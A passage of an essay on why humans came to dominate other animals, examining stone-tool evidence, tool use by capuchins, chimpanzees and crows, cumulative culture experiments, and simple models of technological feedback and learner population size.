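| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 | 446 | 4 |
| *Australopithecus garhi* | 2.5 | 450 | 1 |
| *Paranthropus boisei* | 2.3 to 1.2 | 508 | 6 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.3 to 1.5 | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* | 1.9 to 1.4 | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo sapiens* | today | 1,330 | over 500 |

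The samples are tiny, but the differences are large enough for this purpose. Whoever made the first stone tools probably had a brain about a third the size of a living human's and only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. Hominins were already walking upright when they left footprints at Laetoli in Tanzania 3.66 million years ago, so the known order is upright walking, then stone tools, then large brains.

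This order shows that making stone tools didn't require a large brain, but it doesn't show that tools caused brains to grow. Tattersall and colleagues find it puzzling that the invention of stone tools had no visible effect on brain size among the australopiths, the group that includes *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus*. Marked brain growth came about 1.3 million years after Lomekwi. That is 52,000 generations at 25 years each, whereas a strongly favoured allele can spread through a population in about a hundred. Brain size depends on many genes and on the food supply, so it would change more slowly, but strong selection for larger brains should still have had a visible effect sooner.

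Perhaps the early tools weren't important enough to have much effect. *What the eastern African stone tool evidence tells us* (Shea, 2026) surveys sites between 3.5 and 0.8 million years old. Stoneworking at these sites looks occasional until about 1.9 million years ago, when it became habitual and more varied. The larger-brained *Homo ergaster* and *Homo erectus* appeared at roughly the same time. This timing fits a weaker version of Washburn's thesis, in which brains grew once hominins relied on tools every day, but it would fit equally well if larger brains had made daily toolmaking possible.

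Hand bones raise the same problem. Living humans have a small bony projection at the base of the middle finger that braces the joint against heavy loads. The earliest known example is 1.42 million years old and belonged to *Homo erectus*. Large hand-axes had appeared by about 1.75 million years ago. Key points out that the projection may have made hand-axes practical, or that hand-axes may have favoured individuals who had it, and that too few hand bones survive to show which came first.

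### Toolmakers without dominance

The main problem with the toolmaking explanation is that many animals make or use tools but don't dominate other species. *Impacted Bones* (Hurwitz, Almeida-Warren et al., 2026) puts the share of species known to use tools at less than 1%, but that still includes various monkeys, apes, crows, parrots, otters and elephants. Some of these animals have used tools for a long time.

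The longest detailed record of change in an animal's stone tools comes from Serra da Capivara National Park in Brazil, where bearded capuchins still crack cashew nuts with stones. For *Three thousand years of wild capuchin stone tool use* (2019), Falótico, Proffitt and colleagues excavated 67 square metres at one of the monkeys' feeding sites. They found 1,699 stones longer than two centimetres and identified 122 as capuchin tools or pieces of them, rejecting any stone on which the six analysts did not all agree. Radiocarbon dates divided the finds into four periods, the earliest beginning about 3,000 years ago.

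The oldest hammerstones are small and battered all over, probably because the monkeys were pounding small, soft foods and often hit the stone underneath. By about 250 years ago they were using larger stones, apparently on food even harder than cashews, and most recently they used medium-sized stones on cashews. These changes may reflect a shift in one population's habits, visits by several groups with different tastes, or a time when no cashew trees grew there. But while people went from early iron tools to spacecraft over those three thousand years, some 450 generations of monkeys kept the same technique of putting food on something hard and hitting it with a stone.

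Chimpanzees have an even longer record. *4,300-Year-old chimpanzee sites and the origins of percussive stone technology* (Mercader, Barton and colleagues, 2007) draws its evidence from stones in the rainforest of Côte d'Ivoire that still held traces of starch. Scientific American reported that there were 206 stone pieces and that they resembled the tools and debris of living chimpanzees. Falótico and colleagues note that excavations of chimpanzee sites have found no change in what the tools were for. Today's chimpanzees crack panda nuts, an especially hard kind, with hammers weighing 3 to 15 kilograms, which they carry to the trees. The Max Planck Society's *The Chimpanzee Stone Age* (2007) reports that chimpanzees learn nut-cracking from one another.

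Mercader suspects that such pounding goes back to the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans, about six million years ago, according to Science News' *Chimpanzee Stone Age*. Nobody has found stones that old to confirm it. The excavations also reveal little about most chimpanzee technology, because sticks and leaves rot. Chimpanzees could have improved their termite probes over thousands of years without leaving any evidence, but their stone tools show no sign of developing into more advanced ones.

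New Caledonian crows are more inventive. In the wild they make hooked sticks from branched twigs and cut barbed strips from the edges of leaves. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (2018), von Bayern, Danel and colleagues gave eight captive crows a box with food inside and pieces of stick and tube that were too short to reach the food. Four of the birds fitted two pieces together into a longer tool within about four to six minutes of handling them. Nobody had shown them how, and crows aren't known to build such tools in the wild. One bird, Mango, later made tools from three and four pieces.

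A crow might join pieces because it enjoys doing so. To check this, von Bayern and colleagues sometimes put the food close enough to reach with a single piece. The four birds built a longer tool straight away in 79% of the trials that required one and 29% of those that didn't. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the birds, so the evidence that they built tools to meet a need is good but not conclusive. Human children usually begin inventing tools between the ages of five and nine. The crow's skill has not given it control over other species, and it lives on only a few islands.

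Recent findings have added to the list of tool users. *Flake production* reports that yellow-breasted capuchins, like bearded capuchins, produce sharp flakes by accident when they crack nuts. Space Daily's *Wild blonde capuchin monkeys* (2026) describes the first footage of blonde capuchins opening food with stones. In November 2026, the Wildlife Conservation Society's *Scientists Discover Chimpanzee Tool Use Farther South in Africa Than Ever* announced that chimpanzees in Tanzania's Loasi Forest Reserve fish for termites with grass and bark. Blonde capuchins and chimpanzees are endangered, and all three species depend on humans to leave their forests standing. Conservationists hope discoveries like the one in Loasi will help to protect chimpanzees.

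A defender of the toolmaking explanation can reply that stones for pounding are the wrong kind of tool. Hurwitz and colleagues write that no living primate other than humans makes and uses sharp-edged tools in the wild. A sharp edge can open a carcass or shape wood into a spear. *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools* reports that captive chimpanzees did not make or use flakes on their own. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports a later experiment in which others did no better after demonstrations. Wild chimpanzees may not need knives, since their teeth are sharp enough for what they eat.

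Extinct hominins weaken this reply. *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* had lost the large, self-sharpening canines of earlier apes, so they had a use for cutting edges, and Shea argues that neither can be ruled out as a toolmaker. Researchers found *Paranthropus* teeth with the tools at Nyayanga. Both groups died out, and their disappearance doesn't coincide with any major change in the stone tools of eastern Africa. If either made sharp tools, the tools didn't make it dominant or prevent its extinction.

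### Hands, land and fire

Some animals may be clever enough to benefit from technology but have the wrong bodies for it. Humans can pinch a stone flake hard between the thumb and the side of a finger because they have a long thumb relative to their fingers and a strong muscle that bends the thumb's tip. Chimpanzees have shorter thumbs and lack a separate muscle of this kind, so their grip is less efficient. Key thinks the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees probably already had a fairly long thumb. If so, part of the human hand was suited to toolmaking before stone tools existed, and the hand adapted further in later generations.

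Walking on two legs helps too, because a toolmaker needs to carry things. Kanzi, a captive bonobo who learned to make stone flakes, carried them in his mouth. That works for one small flake but not for a load of stone or meat.

Animals can use tools without hands. Space Daily's *A pet cow has been filmed picking up a handheld brush* (2026) describes a cow that learned to scratch herself with a brush, using the bristles on her back and the smooth handle on her udder and other sensitive parts. The article calls this the first documented flexible tool use in cattle. A person made the brush, but crows make their own tools with only a beak and feet. Still, a bird light enough to fly could hardly swing a heavy hammer or carry enough wood to keep a fire going.

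Fire is the clearest advantage of living on land. People use it to cook food, keep predators away, harden wood, bake clay and extract metal from ore. Key puts the first possible use of fire between 1.5 and 1 million years ago and considers its use certain by 780,000 years ago. An animal that lives underwater can't light a fire, so it has no obvious way to start making metal tools. Water also slows a swinging hammer or a thrown spear. Even on land, the right materials have to be within reach. The chimpanzees that crack panda nuts must carry their hammers to some trees because there is little suitable stone nearby.

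Dolphins show how much the body matters. They have large brains, live for decades and learn from one another. Some use seashells to catch fish, a technique they learn from their mothers (Levengood, 2026, *Dolphins learn how to use tools to hunt for fish*). But with only a beak and flippers, a dolphin can't easily shape one object with another. Better reasoning might help it find and catch fish, but would do little to help it build a net.

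Octopuses, by contrast, have arms that can grip, twist and pull, and in 2009 Julian Finn and colleagues described octopuses in Indonesia that carry coconut shells around and later hide inside them. But most octopuses live for only a year or two and die around the time their eggs hatch. The young can't learn from their parents, so even a brilliant octopus would have to discover everything for itself in that time. Octopuses also live underwater, where they can't make fire.

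Dolphins and octopuses therefore count against the view that intelligence leads to dominance in any body. They count less against the view that human-level intelligence would, because neither animal has shown that it reasons as well as an adult human. A human mind in a dolphin's body might organise other dolphins to drive away sharks or steal from fishing boats, but it is hard to see how it could build a boat.

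### Reliance and improvement

Toolmaking explains how humans, who are slow and have small teeth, could kill elephants and keep lions away from their children. A spear gives them some of the reach and sharpness that other predators had to evolve, and they can put it down when they need their hands for something else. No species without tools controls large land animals nearly as much as humans do.

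It is harder to explain why this happened to only one toolmaker. Hurwitz and colleagues stress that humans depend on tools to survive, whereas a chimpanzee without a hammer can still eat fruit. Dependence makes better tools more valuable, since a poor tool can mean hunger. Yet *A novel tool-use mode in animals* (Jacobs, von Bayern and Osvath, 2016) reports that New Caledonian crows may get much of their daily energy with the help of tools. Those tools have not given the crows power over other animals.

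The oldest widespread stone tools, called Oldowan, were mostly sharp flakes that early hominins struck from larger stones. According to *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication*, these tools show no steady improvement for well over a million years, and most of the variation between them comes from the type of stone, the maker's hands and chance. Later humans did improve on the tools they inherited, but the ability to make tools doesn't by itself explain why, since early hominins had it too.

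## Tools and knowledge that accumulate over generations

Unlike the Oldowan toolmakers, later humans steadily improved the techniques they learned from one another, and over many generations they built up tools and skills that nobody could have invented alone. Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term "cumulative culture" for this in 1993. It includes laws, languages and sciences as well as tools, as Derex explains in *Cumulative Culture* (2026).

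According to the cumulative culture view, humans dominate other animals mainly because of knowledge that whole populations hold and pass on. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) defend this view in *The cultural niche* against Pinker's theory of the cognitive niche. They accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and at reasoning about causes, but argue that nobody is nearly clever enough to work out, in one lifetime, everything they must know to survive in even a single habitat.

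### How a rudder became a keel

Knowledge accumulates as people invent things, copy each other, keep what works and combine elements from different sources. Boyd and colleagues give an example from West Greenland that shows all four. Inuit hunters there used to paddle their kayaks straight at their prey and throw a harpoon over the bow. Guns didn't suit this method, because the kayak veered off course while the hunter took aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried to steady his kayak by trailing a line behind it, but this failed. He then fastened a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships.

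Reimer's idea combined a ship's part with a kayak. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger hunters copied it anyway, perhaps because they admired him. Their versions were crude, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. This accidentally produced the decisive improvement, because plates placed there held the kayak steady enough for shooting. Hunters kept this version and made small improvements over the next fifty years, which led to the modern kayak keel.

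Copying can improve a tool even when the copiers don't know which of its features matter. Suppose a young hunter's uncle has a bow that shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less and has its sinew plaited differently. The hunter copies all three features, though only the plaiting makes a difference. If bows with better plaiting tend to shoot farther, good plaiting will spread, and copying the useless features will only slow the process down. A hunter may even make a better bow than anyone in the previous generation without inventing anything, by combining the best local bow-maker's design with the plaiting of a neighbouring community.

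Copying doesn't help a population merely because it is cheaper than working things out, as a simple model shows. Suppose that the right technique for current conditions is worth b, and that working it out costs c. A share x of the population copies a random member of the previous generation instead, at no cost. In each generation there is a chance u that conditions change and old techniques become useless. Let q be the long-run chance that a copier ends up with a technique that works. Conditions must have stayed the same, and the person copied must have either worked the technique out or copied a good one:

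q = (1 − u)[(1 − x) + x q]

Copiers become more common as long as their average gain, bq, is larger than b − c, the gain of those who work things out for themselves. As copiers spread, more of them copy other copiers, whose techniques may be long out of date, so q falls. With b = 1, c = 0.3 and u = 0.1, copiers stop spreading when they make up about 74% of the population and q is 0.7. Everyone then gains 0.7 on average, the same as before anyone copied.

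Boyd and colleagues use this result against the cognitive niche theory, whose defenders treat social learning as a way to share the effort of making discoveries. Copying raises average fitness only if it also helps the population produce better techniques. This can happen if people copy when a problem is hard and solve it themselves when it is easy, or if each generation starts from the improved tools of the last.

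In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich add that, until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with limited minds and no culture, such as the sophisticated mounds termites build. Like Pinker, they think the human advantage was speed, but they credit it to culture.

### The Franklin expedition

In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route along the north coast of America. They carried a large library and food for three years. The ice trapped them at King William Island, in northern Canada, and when food ran short the crews set off on foot. All 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy, though lead from their tinned food may also have weakened them. Boyd points out in *Culture* that Inuit had been raising children in the same region for at least 700 years.

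The island is home to the Netsilik Inuit. Boyd and colleagues describe what a person needed to know to spend a winter there, when the monthly average temperature is between −25 and −35 °C. The best clothes came from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. Women sewed them with sinew thread, using bone needles so fine that the holes they made were narrower than the thread, and a special double stitch kept the boots waterproof. Families lined their snow houses with skins, and the houses could be 10 to 20 °C inside while the walls stayed frozen. With no trees for firewood, they burned seal fat in carved soapstone lamps with moss wicks.

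To get the fat, hunters had to find the holes that seals keep open in the sea ice. A hunter smelled a hole to check that a seal still used it and felt the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. He then covered the hole with snow, leaving a small opening with a bit of down over it, and waited in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. He used a harpoon with a detachable head on a line, so the wounded seal could not swim away. These skills depended on one another, because people needed the harpoon to get seal fat and burned the fat in lamps to melt ice for drinking water.

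The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island, starting in 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and later completed the first voyage through the passage. Boyd and colleagues conclude that Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Netsilik but lacked their knowledge.

Explorers have failed in warm places too. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes 27 Americans who tried to cross the Isthmus of Darien in Panama in 1854, ignoring the advice of the local Cuna people. Monkeys with much smaller brains were thriving in the same forest, but the Americans could no longer fish after their hook broke, and they poisoned themselves with unfamiliar plants and animals. Six died before a British party with Cuna guides rescued the rest.

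These disasters may have had causes besides a lack of local knowledge, though. Franklin's men had only two years to invent Arctic technology, and with food on board for much of that time, they had little reason to practise sealing until they were already in trouble. There were also many of them. Boyd and colleagues call King William Island rich in game, but they also describe the region as unproductive even by Arctic standards and its Inuit groups as small. Perhaps the island could feed a few families but not a hundred sailors, however skilled. Besides learning from the Netsilik, Amundsen's party had only seven people to feed, which may also have helped it survive.

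However, the shortage of time and practice partly supports the argument. If intelligent adults need far longer than two years to invent what Netsilik children learn while growing up, individual intelligence can't be what kept each generation of Netsilik alive. The objection that there was too little food for so many people is harder to answer, because more knowledge would not have increased the number of seals.

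The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because they were at home and had a lifetime of practice. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and three-pronged fishing spears, and custom required the survivors to bury these tools with their owners. For about forty years, the Polar Inuit could not hunt caribou or catch fish efficiently, though the streams were full of char. They remembered the lost tools but could not recreate them. In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with working versions. The Polar Inuit adopted these at once, and their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow. Their first new kayaks were broad like those of Baffin Island, but over the next half century the design changed back to the slim Greenland form.

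Forty years is long enough to weaken the objection about time. The Polar Inuit were few, though, and a larger population might have included someone able to rebuild a kayak. Their case shows that intelligence and a clear goal don't guarantee that people will recover a lost technique. It is weaker evidence of how much intelligence went into developing the technique.

### Improvement without understanding

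People often use good techniques without knowing why they work. Henrich gives the example of traditional American recipes that add wood ash to maize. The ash releases niacin, a vitamin the body can't otherwise get from the grain, and so prevents the disease pellagra. Cooks who followed the recipe told interviewers that adding ash was just their custom. Another example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and has to be leached and toasted before it is edible. A cook who skipped a step might never notice, because cyanide can cause serious harm over many years in amounts too small to taste.

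In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a device can improve while its makers' understanding stays the same. They gave French university students a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. The students could slide a weight to any of twelve positions on each of the wheel's four spokes. Two factors determined its speed. Weights near the axle made the wheel easier to spin, and a lopsided arrangement could give it a better start.

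The students worked in chains of five, with five tries each. Everyone after the first person saw the previous person's last two designs and their speeds. Students earned money for their own results and for those of the next person in the chain, which gave them a reason to leave good designs behind. After their five tries, they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would reach the bottom first.

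Across 14 chains, the average speed on a student's last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first position to 145.7 in the fifth. The best possible speed was about 154. But the average understanding score was 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the last, a little better than guessing.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both factors, while 32 received one about a single factor and 18 received something irrelevant. Students with a single-factor theory understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of designs.

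Improving the wheel is a much easier problem than improving a bow, and the students had useful hunches about where to put the weights, which must have sped up the improvement. Each chain had only 25 tries, and one patient person might have done as well with the same number. So the experiment shows that a tool can improve without any growth in understanding, but not that the improvement needed several people.

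The psychologist François Osiurak and colleagues argue instead that the process is driven by technical reasoning, the ability to think through how objects act on one another. *Making Cognitive Niches Explicit* summarises their position as holding that social learning only "catalyzes" this ability. In 2021 Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the wheel experiment and found that students' understanding grew as the wheels improved. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes the two versions of the experiment as tests of rival positions, and *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* treats the role of understanding as unsettled. The students' growing understanding could have made the wheels faster, or it could have come from seeing faster wheels.

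Other experiments suggest that reasoning plays at least some role. In a study of basket-making, people with nobody to copy still built baskets and improved them over repeated attempts. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* attributes this partly to their ability to predict the effect of a design change, and concludes that teaching is useful but not essential. A brain-imaging study, *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach how to make tools* (2025), found that brain areas linked to technical reasoning are active even when people are only watching someone else. This suggests that learners think about how a tool works while they copy, though it doesn't show that they have to.

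Understanding probably matters most when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who only copy a technique can succeed while conditions stay the same, but need to know why it works if the usual materials run out or the task changes. For example, when maize spread to Europe without the practice of treating it with ash or lime, many poor people who lived on it developed pellagra.

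Henrich agrees with those who put reasoning first that humans have special abilities for mechanical thinking, but he thinks these evolved because people were already living among increasingly complex tools. He cites research in which children readily reasoned about causes when learning about a tool from someone else, but not when they saw the same events without a person involved. If he is right, part of what looks like individual intelligence is a product of culture. Richerson and Boyd (2020) also give intelligence a role in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*. They argue that the modest intelligence of many people, applied over generations, can produce far better techniques than a single genius could.

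Derex considers it an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it. The wheel and basket experiments fit either answer, because all the participants were human adults who could reason about causes, whether or not they needed to.

### Children, chimpanzees and monkeys at a puzzle box

Comparing humans with other primates can show which abilities accumulation requires. In the 2012 paper *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave the same kind of puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and three- and four-year-old children. Pushing a door aside revealed a small reward, a piece of carrot for the animals or a plain sticker for the children. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a piece of apple or a better sticker. Turning a dial let it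 slide further still, to a grape or the best sticker.

| Group | Number tested | Time with the box | Reached at least stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 35 | 2.5 hours | 19 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees | 33 | 30 hours | 5 | 1 |
| Capuchins | 22, then 18 a year later | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

Dean and colleagues also trained one female in each of four more chimpanzee groups to work all three stages, but this did little to help the rest of her group. They found no sign that the animals failed because others stole their food, because high-ranking animals kept the box to themselves or because they were content with carrot.

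The children, by contrast, treated the box as a shared task. They gave one another 23 clear instructions, such as "push that button there", and handed over 215 rewards they had won. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave away any food. Children who received more instruction reached higher stages, and every child who reached the last stage had benefited from instruction, gifts or copying. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture requires teaching, imitation and a willingness to help others.

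The experiment lacked an important comparison, because no children tried the box alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues later ran this test in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* and found that children could reach the final stage without social support. Teaching may have helped the children in the original groups, but cumulative culture is defined by knowledge beyond what one individual could discover, and the box did not require such knowledge.

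The chimpanzees' failure may also be weaker evidence about their abilities than it seems. The primatologist Victoria Horner told Discover, in *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, that chimpanzees can imitate and help others, and that the data do not prove that they completely lack cumulative culture. They may just be slow to abandon what already works. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* reports an experiment in which chimpanzees learned a laborious way to get food from a box and then saw a quicker one. Few switched until the experimenters made the old method much less efficient, but then most did.

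Children are more willing to try a new method, but they evidently don't automatically keep the better one either. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) tested 167 American children aged three to five. Most of those who had learned an inefficient solution switched when they saw a better one, but 85% of the switchers later went back to the old way.

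Children copy closely even when leaving something out might work better. In other puzzle-box studies that Boyd and colleagues review, an adult demonstrated both necessary and pointless actions on a simple box. Children copied all of them, while chimpanzees mostly skipped the pointless ones and so opened the box more efficiently. But copying everything is safer with a technique like preparing manioc, where nobody can see which step removes the poison. The habit also helps useless or harmful beliefs to spread.

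### Lessons for bees and apes

Two experiments published in March 2024 challenged the view, once held by many researchers, that only humans could learn from others what they could not discover by themselves. One of them, reported in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024), involved 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. Each of two groups had a machine that dispensed peanuts. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and let the drawer close. The chimpanzees tried hard, and each group once broke the lid off, but in three months none of them worked the drawer.

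The researchers then trained one female from each group for about 20 minutes a day over eight days. In the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill. Each had been nearby for at least nine successful demonstrations first, and those that had seen more successes tended to learn sooner. But one chimpanzee, Renate, was nearby for 406 successes and never learned. The experiment doesn't show whether the learners copied the exact sequence or picked up simpler cues about which objects to use and where.

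In the other experiment, described in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red one and uncover sugar solution. Bees in three colonies had access to the boxes for 36 to 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and none opened one. The researchers could train demonstrators only by placing extra sugar under the blue tab and later taking it away. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence while foraging beside a demonstrator, without receiving that extra reward.

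All five bees that succeeded had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes succeeded. A bee following closely behind a squeezing demonstrator was making nearly the same movement itself, so it could learn the movement without imitating in any demanding sense. Bridges and colleagues allow that one bee in a million might solve the box alone, but the average bumblebee forages for only about eight days, which is less time than the colonies had with the box.

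Together, the two studies make it hard to argue that only humans can learn from others what they fail to invent themselves. But neither shows knowledge accumulating, because people designed the solution and taught it to the first animal, and no chimpanzee or bee then added a step. Wild bumblebees in temperate regions would have trouble accumulating knowledge, because their colonies usually last a single year and the young queens that survive may have learned little from experienced workers.

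The evidence of improvement over generations is better in other species. When people moved bighorn sheep to places where earlier herds had died out, the sheep did not migrate at first. Over decades, they migrated farther and got better at reaching fresh grass at higher altitudes, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*. In an experiment, pairs of homing pigeons found more efficient routes when researchers kept replacing one member of the pair with a newcomer. However, a single pigeon could in principle have found the best route, so the experiment does not meet the part of the definition about individual limits. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) reports that humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex.

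Wild chimpanzees may be closer to the human case. The primatologist Christophe Boesch compared nut-cracking, honey extraction and termite fishing at several sites and argued that chimpanzees had developed local techniques by building on more widely shared skills. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* takes the argument seriously but notes that Boesch inferred this history from present differences. Stone hammers from excavated chimpanzee sites can't confirm that history because their uses have not changed.

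### Open-ended culture

If other animals can accumulate improvements, accumulation alone can't explain human dominance. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, propose that human culture is distinctive because it has no evident limit. They compared it with animal cultures, epigenetic inheritance (inherited chemical changes that alter how genes work without changing the DNA sequence) and parental effects (such as a mother's influence on her young through food or care). The last two can be stable and can accumulate, but Morgan told SciTechDaily that they run into constraints and stop, whereas human culture "never has to stop". The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* explains that animal cultures also affect only a few activities, such as courtship and feeding, while human cultures keep expanding to new ones.

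Weapons show this difference. Generations of hunters could refine a spear-thrower, a stick that lengthens the arm, until it was as good as a lever can be, but that would not have given them a bow. A bow stores energy in bent wood, so someone had to make use of a different natural effect. Once people had bows, they could improve those too, and were no longer held back by the limits of the spear-thrower.

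Open-endedness distinguishes humans from other animals better than accumulation alone does. It also explains why the difference matters for dominance, since prey and rivals have time to adapt to a species whose techniques reach a limit. But it doesn't explain why human culture is open-ended. Derex suggests that open-ended culture may require people to set themselves new goals, build complex things from simple parts and see analogies between different problems. These are plausibly abilities of individual minds, so intelligence may be needed to remove the limits on culture even if it isn't needed for each improvement.

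The proposal is also hard to test, because a culture that is still changing could stop later, and one that seems to have stopped may still be changing slowly. Someone studying hominin stone tools two million years ago would probably have thought that their makers' culture had reached its limit.

### Complexity in stone

Archaeologists can try to date when knowledge began to accumulate by counting the steps in making a stone tool. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault did this for 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, covering the past 3.3 million years. They counted the distinct procedures, or "procedural units", in each sequence and compared the totals with a baseline of 1 to 6 for what toolmakers could manage without accumulated knowledge.

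Until about 1.8 million years ago, the sequences had two to four units, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*. Between then and about 600,000 years ago they had four to seven, roughly the top of the baseline. After that, the number rose quickly, to between 5 and 18. In ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), Paige says one would expect both the unusual complexity and its rapid increase from hominins who relied on cumulative culture. Hearths and structures built from shaped logs also appear in the broad period after about 600,000 years ago.

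Counting the steps needed to make stone tools can miss early accumulation. People could have accumulated knowledge about plants, hides or wooden spears long before 600,000 years ago without leaving any sign of it in stone. They could also have improved a simple tool over generations without adding a step, for example by choosing better rock. The date is therefore stronger evidence that accumulation had begun by then than that it hadn't begun earlier.

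Work since 2024 has not produced an agreed date for the start of cumulative culture. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* describes hand-axes at Jaljulia in Israel from which toolmakers had struck flakes of a planned shape. It repeats an earlier proposal that such hand-axes are evidence of cumulative culture by the end of the Lower Palaeolithic, the long first period of the Stone Age, because people had extended an old technique to do something new.

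Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, searched the dates of African Oldowan sites for gaps and found none long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the knowledge of how to make stone tools and had to start again. The record would look much the same whether each generation taught the next or flaking stone was easy enough for hominins to reinvent often, so continuity alone isn't evidence of accumulation.

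The skill may be older than the tools archaeologists have found. Key used the spacing of known finds to estimate when flaking began. The estimate is about 3.9 million years ago if the disputed tools from Lomekwi are included. On that estimate, hominins made stone tools for more than three million years before their techniques clearly rose above Paige and Perreault's baseline.

The date also bears on why brains grew. Henrich argues that cumulative culture began well over a million years ago and drove brain expansion over the last two million years, because individuals needed to store and use a growing body of knowledge. But brains were growing long before stone tools became so complex. Either early knowledge accumulated in forms that didn't survive, or something else started the growth and culture took over later. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) describes one alternative, in which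 hunters' prey became smaller during the Ice Age and this jointly favoured better technology, sharper minds and closer cooperation.

Even the later date leaves nearly 600,000 years between the rise in complexity and the first farms. For most of that time, people accumulated knowledge but controlled no more than a small part of the land, and their numbers stayed low. Something must have sped up the accumulation.

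## When better tools help to make better tools

Accumulation speeds up when the tools people already have help them make the next ones. A sharp axe makes it quicker to shape a bow, and a furnace produces the metal for a better furnace. Each gain then speeds up the next, which makes accumulation a runaway process. How fast the process runs, and whether it leaves rivals behind, depends on how strongly the rate of accumulation responds to the tools people already have.

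### Weak and strong feedback

Let T be the stock of tools and techniques, and suppose it grows at the rate

dT/dt = c T^φ

Here c sets the general pace, and φ (phi) is how strongly existing tools help people make new ones. If φ is 0, old tools don't help, and people add the same amount in every period. If φ is above 0, a larger stock of tools grows by more per period. As the stock gets larger, its percentage growth rate falls if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ is exactly 1 (which is exponential growth), and rises if φ is above 1.

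Suppose that T starts at 1 and c is 0.1, so that the stock initially grows at the same rate whatever φ is. The solutions for three values of φ are

- φ = 0.5: T = (1 + 0.05t)²
- φ = 1: T = e^(0.1t)
- φ = 1.5: T = 1 / (1 − 0.05t)²

| φ | Stock at t = 10 | Stock at t = 19 | Time for 1st doubling | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
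| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

Halfway through, the three cases are easy to confuse if the data are rough, but by t = 19 they differ widely. With φ = 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 units of time, and the formula gives an infinite stock at t = 20.

Real growth never reaches infinity. Materials and energy are finite, and people need time to build and try out each new tool, so doubling times can't keep getting shorter. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024) adds a mathematical reason, which is that growth reaches infinity only if it is perfectly smooth. If the same process moves in steps, each step adds a finite amount, and the total is finite at every date. So when a curve fitted to real data heads for infinity on some date, we can conclude at most that the pattern will break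 before then.

### How many learners a skill needs

Feedback also requires that people keep what they have. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich worked out how many learners it takes to keep a difficult skill alive. Suppose that N learners all copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most of them end up worse than that person, because watching someone work doesn't reveal everything. Let α be the typical shortfall and β the spread of the learners' results. A few learners do better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. If the results follow a certain bell-like curve with a long upper tail, average skill changes in each generation by

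−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many learners to produce an exceptional one. People keep or improve the skill only if N is larger than

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

A skill needs a pool of about 616 learners when α/β is 7, about 1,670 when it is 8, and about 4,550 when it is 9. Skills that are only somewhat harder to copy therefore need a much larger pool. Varied mistakes help because some turn out to be improvements.

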